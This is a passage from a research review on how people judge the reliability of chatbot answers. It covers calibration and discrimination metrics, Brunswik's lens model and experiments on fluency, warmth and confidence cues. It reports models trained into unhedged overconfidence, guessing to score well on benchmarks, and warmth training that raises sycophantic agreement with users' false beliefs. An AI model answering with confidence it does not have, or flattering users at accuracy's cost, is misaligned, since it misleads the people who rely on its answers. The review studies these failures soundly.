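The tenant might correctly believe that the assistant gets four in five answers right, yet be as confident in a wrong number of days as in a correct rule about deposits. Researchers therefore measure both calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right, and discrimination, which is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Both measures apply to the numerical confidence a model attaches to its answer and to a person's confidence after reading it, so researchers can compare the two on the same scale.

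Both measures can be computed from a set of answers, each with a confidence and a mark of right or wrong. They don't require r(x), the chance of a right answer to one particular question, which nobody can observe.

### Calibration and discrimination

The most common measure of poor calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 70% to 80% and 80% to 90%, and finds how far the average confidence in each bin lies from the share of its answers that were right. ECE averages these distances, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

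ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

N is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, conf is that bin's average confidence, and acc is its share of right answers. An ECE of 0 is perfect, and 0.10 means confidence is off by ten percentage points on average. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) points out that one value can reflect a mixture of overconfidence and underconfidence, because the formula ignores the direction of each error.

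For discrimination, the usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counted as half:

AUC = (1 / N₊N₋) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ 1(Cᵢ > Cⱼ) + ½ · 1(Cᵢ = Cⱼ) ]

The index i runs over the N₊ right answers and j over the N₋ wrong ones, C is the confidence, and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The name comes from a graph of how many right and wrong answers lie above each possible cut-off.) Counting ties as half matters in chat because many cues take only one or two values. The formula printed by Steyvers and colleagues counts ties as zero, so a cue that never changed would score 0 instead of 0.5.

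AUC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every one of them leaves it unchanged. ECE depends on their actual values.

### A badge on a hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a notice under every answer reads "80% accurate". If a user believes the notice, they are 80% confident in every answer. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so ECE is 0. The user is equally confident in right and wrong answers, so AUC is 0.5.

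If a badge that reads "high confidence" or "low confidence" replaces the notice, and it reads "high" on 72 of the 80 right answers and 6 of the 20 wrong ones, then 92% of the 78 "high" answers are right, compared with 36% of the 22 "low" answers. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the chance that the right answer has "high" and the wrong one "low" is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The chance that both have the same badge is 0.34. Ties count as half, so AUC is 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80.

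A user may notice the badge but respond to it too weakly, giving "high" answers an 85% chance of being right and "low" answers 75%. The user still ranks "high" answers above "low" ones, so AUC stays at 0.80, but ECE is now 0.78 × 0.073 + 0.22 × 0.386, or about 0.14. The user may then act on too few answers or too many, depending on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, acting is worthwhile only above 90%. The user therefore ignores all the answers and misses a net gain of 72 − (6 × 9) = 18 from the "high" ones. If harm and benefit are equal, acting is worthwhile above 50%, so the user also acts on the "low" answers, which are wrong 14 times and right 8 times.

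The badge's meaning also depends on what people ask. Suppose the questions get harder, so that only 40 answers in 100 are right, while the badge still reads "high" on 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It then reads "high" on 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so an answer marked "high" is right 67% of the time. AUC doesn't change, but a user who learned on the easier questions that "high" answers are right 92% of the time and "low" answers 36% of the time now has an ECE of 0.27.

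| What the user sees and believes | Right answers in 100 | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant notice; believes 80% | 80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Badge; believes 92% for "high", 36% for "low" | 80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Badge; believes 85% and 75% | 80 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Badge; still believes 92% and 36% on harder questions | 40 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.23 |

The last column shows the average squared difference between the user's belief and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and the measure rewards both calibration and discrimination. The user who underreacts to the badge scores slightly better than the perfectly calibrated user who sees the constant notice.

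An AUC of 0.80 is respectable. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published results on factual questions and finds that models' own confidence signals mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85. It also simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUC of 0.71. Cutting that model's error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers means discarding 52% of its correct ones. With an AUC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only with an AUC of 0.95 or more. A user who skips doubtful answers loses correct ones at the same rate.

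### Brunswik's lens

ECE and AUC measure how well belief follows reliability, but when it follows badly, they don't show whether the cues are uninformative or the person misuses them. The lens model separates these two causes. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed it in the mid-twentieth century, from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider, to describe how people use cues to judge something they cannot observe. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes each cue as having an ecological validity, the strength of its relation to the truth, and a utilisation, the strength of its relation to the person's judgement. The person's achievement is the correlation between their judgement and the truth.

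In chat, the truth is whether the answer is right, the cues are features such as tone, length, links and badges, and the judgement is the user's belief. Cue validity depends on the system and the questions people ask, and cue use on the user. Brunswik assumed that cues are always uncertain signs of the truth, contrary to Gibson's view that people perceive what matters directly.

In the classic application, from 1955, Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to Rorschach inkblots, then compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard test. The median correlation was 0.47. Hammond also knew how each feature related to the test scores, so he could examine how the psychologists used the features separately from how well the features could predict the scores.

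In 1964 several psychologists turned the model into an equation. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, explain how it works. A researcher fits two linear regressions to the same cues, one predicting the truth and the other predicting the person's judgement. Achievement is then

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

Rₑ is how well the cues predict the truth when weighted as well as possible. Rₛ is how consistently the person's judgements follow their own weights. G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions, and is high when the person's weights are close to the best ones. C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is above zero if, for example, the person has picked up a useful cue that the researcher left out. When C is zero, achievement is G × Rₑ × Rₛ.

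The badge example shows why the separation is useful. On the original 100 answers, the badge's correlation with being right is 0.58, so a user who consistently follows only the badge has an achievement of 0.58. If another user gives equal weight to the answer's length, which is unrelated to both the badge and correctness, G falls to 0.71 and achievement to 0.41. If that user is also inconsistent, with an Rₛ of 0.8, achievement drops to 0.33. Someone who saw only the 0.33 might try to improve the badge, even though the drop from 0.58 came from the user's weighting and inconsistency. But teaching users to read the cues perfectly could raise achievement to at most 0.58 unless they had other knowledge to draw on.

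Because correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of belief, the equation also gives a score of 0.58 to the user who moves only between 85% and 75%. It measures something close to discrimination, so calibration needs a separate check. A linear regression is also only a rough fit when the truth is yes or no.

Karelaia and Hogarth combined results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 individual judgements. Average achievement was 0.55, with G at 0.81, Rₑ at 0.79 and Rₛ at 0.80. People weighted cues about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones, but less well when there were many cues. G averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more. Karelaia and Hogarth also estimated that achievement would rise to 0.64 if each person's own weights were applied with perfect consistency. Both results favour combining several weak cues into one display, provided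 that somebody knows how to weight them. Most of the tasks were very unlike chat, though, and a typical chat window may have a much lower Rₑ than 0.79.

### From actual to perceived trustworthiness

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) adapts the lens model to AI systems. Its Trustworthiness Assessment Model distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from the user's perception of it, which is based on cues. Its four conditions for an accurate assessment come from the psychologist David Funder's work on how people judge one another's personalities. Cues must be relevant and available, which depends on the system, and the user must detect them and use them correctly.

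The tenant's assessment could go wrong at any of these points. A record of how often the model is right about local tenancy law would be highly relevant, but the developer may never have compiled one. If it exists, it may sit behind a faint link that the tenant doesn't notice. A tenant who does find it may take "85% correct" as a promise about this particular answer. A warm, human-like manner, by contrast, is always available and easy to notice. Schlicker and colleagues give it as an example of a cue that can greatly raise perceived trustworthiness but is unrelated to what the system can do.

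In this model, actual trustworthiness is the degree to which a system meets a particular user's standards for a particular task, so it differs from r(x). A novice may reasonably accept a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time, while an expert who does better alone may want 95%. A system can also meet the standard for one user but not for another who has the same standard. If a light-skinned user and a dark-skinned user both want 90% accuracy from a skin-cancer classifier that is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it meets the standard only for the light-skinned user. This definition accommodates differences in stakes well, but it makes actual trustworthiness impossible to measure directly. Most of the cues discussed in the paper concern the system as a whole, but the paper notes that end users must also decide whether a single output belongs to the 5% that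 the documentation reports as wrong.

The model has a second level, where one person's assessment becomes another person's cue. For example, a certifier relies on a developer's test results, a manager relies on the certifier's label, and the staff respond to the manager's enthusiasm. These secondary cues save effort, and they reflect the standards of whoever produced them.

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) used the model to study a German university's own chatbot, which differed from commercial ones mainly in its interface. It had the university's logo and colours, and it warned about errors only on the login page. The 116 people who used both it and ChatGPT trusted the university's system more and reported noticing fewer false statements from it. This is consistent with people taking the logo as a sign of quality. But the study surveyed existing users,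 who may have brought different tasks to the two systems, so it cannot show that the logo was the cause.

Designers also need to know which cues to offer. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) call a trustworthiness cue warranted if it meets three conditions. The maker uses it truthfully, without intending to deceive. It is relevant, meaning it reflects the model's ability, the intentions behind it or the soundness of its process. It also leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust.

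Researchers can test the calibration condition by varying the model's quality and checking whether people's trust changes with it. Since this is expensive, Liao and Sundar offer a shortcut. A cue will probably pass if its users are able and motivated to think it through, or if it doesn't trigger a baseless rule of thumb, such as assuming that a system that gives explanations must be capable. For truthfulness, they borrow from evolutionary theories of animal signalling, in which signals stay reliable because they are too hard to fake. They recommend that the industry favour "expensive" cues, such as outside certification and long audit records, but admit that these could shut out smaller firms.

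The "80% accurate" notice can meet all three conditions. It is true, it concerns the model's ability, and if the developer updates it, trust will rise and fall with the model's accuracy. Its AUC is still 0.5 because it is the same for every answer. Liao and Sundar wrote the conditions for trust in a model, so a cue can meet them without distinguishing the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

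### Trust, belief and reliance

The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on automated machinery. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) credits it to a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir. On that account, trust is calibrated when it corresponds exactly to what the system can do. The standard review, *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they could be harmed. It describes two failures. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately, and disuse is rejecting its capabilities.

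Lee and See also argued that a correct overall level of trust is not enough. They separated calibration from resolution, which is how closely changes in trust match changes in trustworthiness, and from specificity, which is whether people distinguish between a system's components. Resolution is the closest of the three to discrimination, but a chat user's trust needs to change between two answers from the same function, perhaps a minute apart.

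Studies of AI use measure at least three things that people call trust in everyday speech. Trust in the strict sense is an attitude, usually towards the whole system, and is measured with questionnaires. Belief is the probability a person gives to one answer being right, and is used to calculate ECE and AUC. Reliance is what the person then does with the answer. Trust scores are the easiest of the three to collect but the least informative about judgement. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, concludes that a high or low trust score cannot establish good judgement by itself, because good judgement depends on whether trust responds to evidence and whether the person's actions suit the risk.

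The three can also diverge for good reasons. A person may trust a system highly and still do a task by hand because a mistake would have serious consequences. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students rated human experts as more competent than AI but relied on them less, because the AI was always available, kept their questions anonymous and spared them the embarrassment of asking. Changing those students' beliefs about the AI's accuracy might have had little effect on how often they used it.

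Agreement with a model is weak evidence of reliance, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes, because the person may already have had the same answer in mind. Asking for the person's answer both before and after they see the model's output solves this. Studies also usually count overreliance and underreliance by outcome, as wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, so they can count sound decisions as failures. For example, suppose accepting a wrong answer does a user as much harm as accepting a right one does good. If the user reads the badge perfectly and acts only on "high" answers, they accept 6 wrong answers and reject 8 right ones. That counts as 14 failures in 100 answers, although the user made no error of judgement. The fair comparison is with the best result anyone could get from the same cues, which may still include many errors.

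### What readers can tell from an answer

Steyvers and colleagues compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers, both expressed as probabilities. They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, and a small version of GPT-4o on short trivia questions. For each answer, they obtained the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to tokens, which users do not normally see. They then recruited 301 people online in the United States and showed each person 40 questions with the model's explanations. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the model was right.

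In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read explanations in the models' default style. The researchers computed an AUC for each participant and averaged the AUCs.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's own confidence | Average AUC of readers' beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

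Readers did only a little better than chance, although the models contained a usable signal. The researchers call this difference the discrimination gap. There was also a calibration gap, with readers' ECE much higher than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers were overconfident. With GPT-3.5, people who rated their expertise in a topic above 50% had an average AUC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest, but there was no real evidence that the groups differed.

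The choice of questions probably widened the calibration gap. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. A reader who expected the accuracy of everyday use would therefore have looked overconfident. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the low AUC, because readers who misjudge the average accuracy can still rank the answers by how likely they are to be correct.

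The second experiment, with the other 179 participants, varied the explanations. The models wrote each one to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and at one of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest, about 9 words, gave only the answer and the expression of confidence. People's confidence closely followed the wording, rising with each step from "not sure" to "sure", and it also rose with length. Yet the average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest, so the extra text made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the lens model's terms, length had high use and no validity. The lack of validity was partly built into the experiment, which assigned lengths regardless of whether the answer was right, so it doesn't show whether length carries some information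 in ordinary answers.

The researchers then simulated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. Participants had seen the three wordings regardless of how confident the model was, so some trials happened to pair "not sure" with low confidence and "sure" with high. The researchers set two cut-offs on model confidence, kept only the matching trials and recalculated the scores. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, although people's calibration generally remained worse than the models'. This supports the conclusion that default explanations fail to convey how confident the model is, which a few words could do. However, no participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the wording more, or stop noticing it.

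Participants' better beliefs about the model's reliability did not lead them to better decisions. In the multiple-choice part, people gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time and were about as accurate overall (51% against 52% for GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% for PaLM2). When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while its answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Restricting the analysis to matched wording did not improve these results. Participants could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with, and they had to choose an option without abstaining or consulting another source. The tenant can leave the letter unsent or open the housing advice site, so doubt could be useful to them even though it did not help participants in this experiment.

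All three models are long superseded, and newer ones could differ in how reliable they are or in how reliable people believe them to be. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) bears on people's beliefs, though it measured their confidence in their own answers. Its 1,364 participants answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer and stated confidence. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but their confidence rose more, from 69% to 85%, so they became more overconfident.

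The most accurate model is not always the best calibrated, as *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found when it compared the confidence that 15 recent models stated on 200 questions. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), all eight models tested on MMMU-Pro, a hard set of questions with images, were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 had an ECE of 0.108, and the largest gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy was almost 60 percentage points. When a model states its confidence can matter as much as which model is used. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models how confident they were before and after solving a problem. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUC of 0.50 beforehand, which is chance, and 0.79 afterward.

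## Fluent, long and conversational answers

The fluency of a chat answer is a by-product of training and was not designed to show reliability. Norman called this kind of cue an accidental signifier, like a crowd on a railway platform, which suggests that the train has not yet left. Readers still use fluency to judge whether an answer is reliable. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Polish and friendliness may affect readers in the same way.

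### Why easy reading feels like truth

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes in a message. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in all three sessions, and their ratings rose with repetition whether or not they were true. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found a related effect without repetition. They showed statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background, and people more often judged the easy-to-read ones true. The usual explanation is that people notice how easily they take in a statement and mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

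Believing familiar claims makes some sense outside the laboratory, because people hear many true things more often than false ones. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) reports an experiment with four health texts in which the false texts seemed newer to readers than the true ones (4.54 against 3.75 on a seven-point scale). Readers also found texts less credible when they seemed new, so relying on familiarity weakly favored the true texts.

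Polished prose could also be a useful cue. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, explain this with the idea, mentioned earlier, of signals that are hard to fake. Articulate prose used to take education and editing, so people who knew their subject tended to write better text than people who did not. Polish was never a perfect sign, as Gibson's demagogue shows. But a language model easily produces the same polish whether or not the content is right, so the difference readers had learned to look for disappears.

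The early experiments varied repetition and legibility, though, not the quality of the prose. Applying their results to chat answers is an inference, and some of the evidence below suggests that ease of reading is only part of the explanation.

### Equally polished errors

Zhang and colleagues had 81 people with no claimed expertise in the subjects each rate three academic-style summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The researchers wrote the false summaries, inventing a "Hua Dynasty" and a molecule called "Theanine-B", and matched them to the true ones in length and tone. When the summaries had no label or indicator, the fabricated ones averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that chance could easily explain. One participant said they judged by "how the text was worded and flowed".

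The comparison is flawed because the true and fabricated texts in the unlabelled condition covered different topics. The fabricated texts were about silk and matcha and the true one was about quantum computing, so readers may have found quantum computing harder to believe. The texts were also matched for polish, so polish could not help readers tell which were true. The experiment therefore shows that readers had little to go on when style was equal, but not how similar in style models' true and false answers usually are.

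In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested several models on factual and medical questions and found that each extra 100 characters in an answer was associated with an error rate 0.32 percentage points lower. An answer 500 characters longer, or roughly an extra paragraph, was therefore about 1.6 points less likely to be wrong. Length is a slightly valid cue to accuracy, but far too weak to justify much extra confidence in the tenant's two paragraphs.

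### How training favours the unhedged answer

Wording would be a better cue if models sounded doubtful when they were likely to be wrong. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave nine models from 2023 the same 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 different instructions. With a basic instruction, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When the instructions asked for such expressions or for step-by-step reasoning, the models expressed certainty in 20% of answers and doubt in 14%. Answers with a confident phrase did tend to be right more often, but only 53% of them were correct, compared with 32% of those with a doubtful phrase and the 25% expected from guessing.

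Leaving out a hedge is also a cue, because readers take an unhedged answer as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on that answer or look it up themselves. People relied on openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on plain openings such as "The answer is" about as often. They relied on doubtful openings only about 10% of the time.

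Confident errors can also do lasting damage. In a longer game, with 50 rounds and feedback after each, players chose correctly 97% of the time when the AI's wording always matched its correctness. Another group saw five confidently worded errors in the first 20 rounds. They chose correctly only 86% of the time even in rounds where the wording did match, and they began to rely slightly more on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. Five correct answers with needless hedging had no such effect. Each group had only 25 people, but the difference is a reason to worry more about confident errors than about needless hedging.

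Zhou and colleagues traced the models' confident wording partly to training on human preferences. Before this training, models used more doubtful phrases than confident ones, and afterwards they used more confident ones. The researchers also tested a publicly available reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters during training. Given only the opening phrase of an answer, it scored plain statements at 4.03 on average, confident ones at 0.82 and doubtful ones at −1.86. In the human judgements used to train it, doubtful phrases appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose.

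Confident phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so the raters preferred plain statements to explicit claims of confidence. Readers take plain statements as confident too. The gap in the human data is small, and some of it may reflect quality, since hedged texts may also be worse. Differences in answer quality cannot explain the reward model's scores, because the texts it scored contained no answers that could be right or wrong.

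Test scoring pushes models the same way by rewarding guesses. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average. In the earlier notation, α is zero, so any guess is worth making, whereas a tenant with a month's rent at stake would want the model to be fairly sure. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most leading benchmarks score answers this way, and that developers who compete on them end up training models to guess. They proposed that tests should penalise errors and state the penalty in the instructions.

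Some models have since become more willing to decline to answer. In OpenAI's own 2025 comparison on short, difficult factual questions, its older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and left 1% unanswered. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the older model higher. By 2026, errors had also become harder to provoke. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) looked for questions that earlier search-equipped models had failed on and found that current models could answer most of them.

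### When "I don't know" disappears

A fluent answer can also make users less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, so that a model trained mostly on text would have little to draw on. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

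| Experiment | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, AI available |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| 2, with money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: as 1b | 32% | 2% |
| 3, with money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% |
| 4, with money at stake | 39% | 7% |

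In experiments 2 to 4, when no money was at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The AI's advice therefore led some people to wrong answers on questions they would have gotten right on their own.

Only experiment 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. AI access raised the average from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake and from 29.6 to 75.9 when it was not. People rated their confidence after every question, including those they declined to answer, so part of the rise comes from people with AI saying "I don't know" less often. This cannot explain much of it, because even if everyone who declined had reported zero confidence, the remaining answers in the group with neither AI nor money at stake would have averaged only about 36.

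People with money at stake gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% confident. In experiment 3, they asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for people without stakes, and they declined to answer more often. But the published rates imply that the average person with AI still lost about 36 cents over the six questions, while the average person without it lost about 3 cents.

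Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following such poor advice cannot have been sensible delegation, but that is clear only in hindsight. Participants had little reason to suspect that film details were a weak spot, and someone who had found chatbots right on most factual questions had reason to expect another right answer. If the model had been right nine times in ten, using its answer instead of saying "I don't know" would have been a good bet at these stakes. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but were often right on the others. The experiments therefore show what happens when a model fails where users don't expect it to, but not how often ordinary use goes wrong.

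They also don't isolate fluency, because no group received the same wrong answers in clumsy or hesitant prose. People may have been responding to the wording, to their general trust in AI or just to having something to write down, and the researchers leave open which it was.

### Chatty and warm answers

Other experiments have varied the style of an answer while keeping its content the same. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar report a preregistered experiment with 477 people who believed they were testing a new AI health assistant. (This is Mengqi Liao, not the Liao of the 2022 paper on trustworthiness cues.) Each participant submitted one prompt from a prepared set and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the more conversational assistant more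 credible. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational style keeps people from calling to mind the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement.

The experiment also varied how people could verify the answers. One group had no verification tool, one saw a small icon warning of possible errors, one could click a button to check the information, and one had to click it to proceed. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), the university's account of the study, reports that the icon alone was not enough and that trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it. People who choose to check may already be more doubtful, which is a reason to include the compulsory button. Every answer in the experiment was false,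 so any loss of trust counted as an improvement, and the experiment could not show whether a drier manner would also have made people trust correct answers less.

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people. They received the same information, in accurate and faulty versions, as a static encyclopedia page, a chat answer that typed itself out, or a voice assistant's speech. In the second experiment, people were worse at telling accurate texts from faulty ones in the chat version than on the static page, but the first experiment found no significant difference. Readers rated the chat and the page about equally easy to process (5.95 and 5.97 out of 7 in the first experiment), but chat gave them a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being (3.72,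 compared with 2.49 for the page). That sense is therefore a likelier cause of the poorer judgement in the second experiment than ease of reading.

Warmth, meaning a friendly and caring manner, is the part of conversational style that developers can most easily adjust. In its summary of earlier research, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) ranks warmth above competence as an influence on people's trust in AI.

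Reliance seems harder to change. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played the capital-cities game with two AI agents, one of which began half its replies with a greeting. "I'm happy to help!" raised the agent's perceived warmth by 49% but people's reliance on it by less than 3%. Reliance followed perceived competence more closely than warmth. Players never saw the answers, so the game could not measure how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

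Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, a chatbot that answered three of them correctly, and access to web search. Half the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the other half used a warm one that gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer to continue. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer (p = .030). It also nearly doubled the odds of agreeing with a right one, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). Overall accuracy did not change significantly. The two effects are so similar that warmth probably made people more likely to agree with any answer, although the paper emphasises the added agreement with wrong ones.

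Training a model to be warmer can also make its answers less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues retrained five models, including GPT-4o, on conversations whose replies they had rewritten to be warmer while keeping the content. The models' error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to nearly 12 when the user expressed sadness. Two models retrained to be cold and concise did about as well as the originals or better. Among these models, then, a warmer manner was a sign of lower reliability, though people tend to read it as a sign of higher reliability. Someone who uses only one assistant can't make that comparison, because its manner varies little between answers.

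### Whether a plainer style helps

A plainer style helps people tell right answers from wrong ones if it makes them find wrong answers less credible and right answers just as credible as before. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found this pattern when they asked 405 people in Poland to rate the credibility of two true and two false health texts on a scale from 1 to 5. The texts were laid out as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post.

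| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

Format did not significantly affect how believable readers found the true texts, but they found the false ones most believable in the two conversational formats. Frequent users of language models were no less susceptible than others. The study used only four texts, so the result could depend on the particular claims, one of which recommended urine therapy. The formats also differed in more than writing style, since the article had a photograph and the forum post carried a username that suggested medical expertise.

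The warmth experiment instead suggests a general shift in trust. Whether such a shift is harmful depends on how often the model is right. Suppose users of a neutral chatbot accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and a warm manner doubles the odds of acceptance in both cases, to about 89% and 57%. If half of 100 answers are wrong, as in the experiment, warmth leads users to accept about four more right answers and nine more wrong ones. If only five are wrong, users accept about eight more right answers and, on average, less than one more wrong one. In that case, a colder manner would leave users worse off unless accepting a wrong answer did about ten times as much harm as accepting a right one did good.

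A plain style applied to every answer still can't by itself show readers which answers are wrong, because it is the same for all of them. It can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only by leaving them freer to judge the content. That may work for urine therapy, because most people know enough to be suspicious of it. It helps the tenant much less, because a wrong number of days looks as reasonable as the right one in any tone.

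## Confidence scores and hedged wording

A confidence score, unlike a plain style, can vary with the answer because the system computes it separately for each answer, or even for each word. The tenant might see "85% confident" under the number of days, or an answer that opens with "I'm not sure, but". How much this helps depends on how well the underlying number separates right answers from wrong ones, how much information is lost when that number is turned into a label or a phrase, and what the tenant does after reading it.

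### Where the number comes from

The cheapest method uses the token probabilities that the network computes anyway. Suppose the assistant writes "30" at a point where the network gave "30" a probability of 0.6 and "60" a probability of 0.3. The score for the number of days is then 0.6. Many words consist of several tokens, and Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, combine these by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities. A word whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets a score of

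exp[(ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.5) / 3] ≈ 0.71,

so the interface can show its uncertainty as 0.29. The weakness of this method is that a token competes with other wordings as well as with other facts. If "thirty" and "a month" were also likely, "30" gets a low score even though all three give the tenant about the same period. Companies also often withhold token probabilities from outside developers, as *ConfidenceBench* points out.

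Another method is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.8 as the next token, the score is 0.8. The developer can also ask for a percentage at this stage. *Beyond Calibration* gave each model the question and its finished answer, and told it to estimate the chance that the answer was correct without solving the problem again.

With verbalised uncertainty, the model includes a level of confidence in its answer, as in "30 days, confidence 90". This works with any model because the developer needs only the text output. But the 90 is also predicted text, so it may not match the probabilities inside the network.

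A developer can also ask the same question many times and see how far the answers agree. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, score a sentence s by drawing K further answers R₁ to R_K and computing

conf(s) = 1 − (1/K) Σₖ [Rₖ contradicts s],

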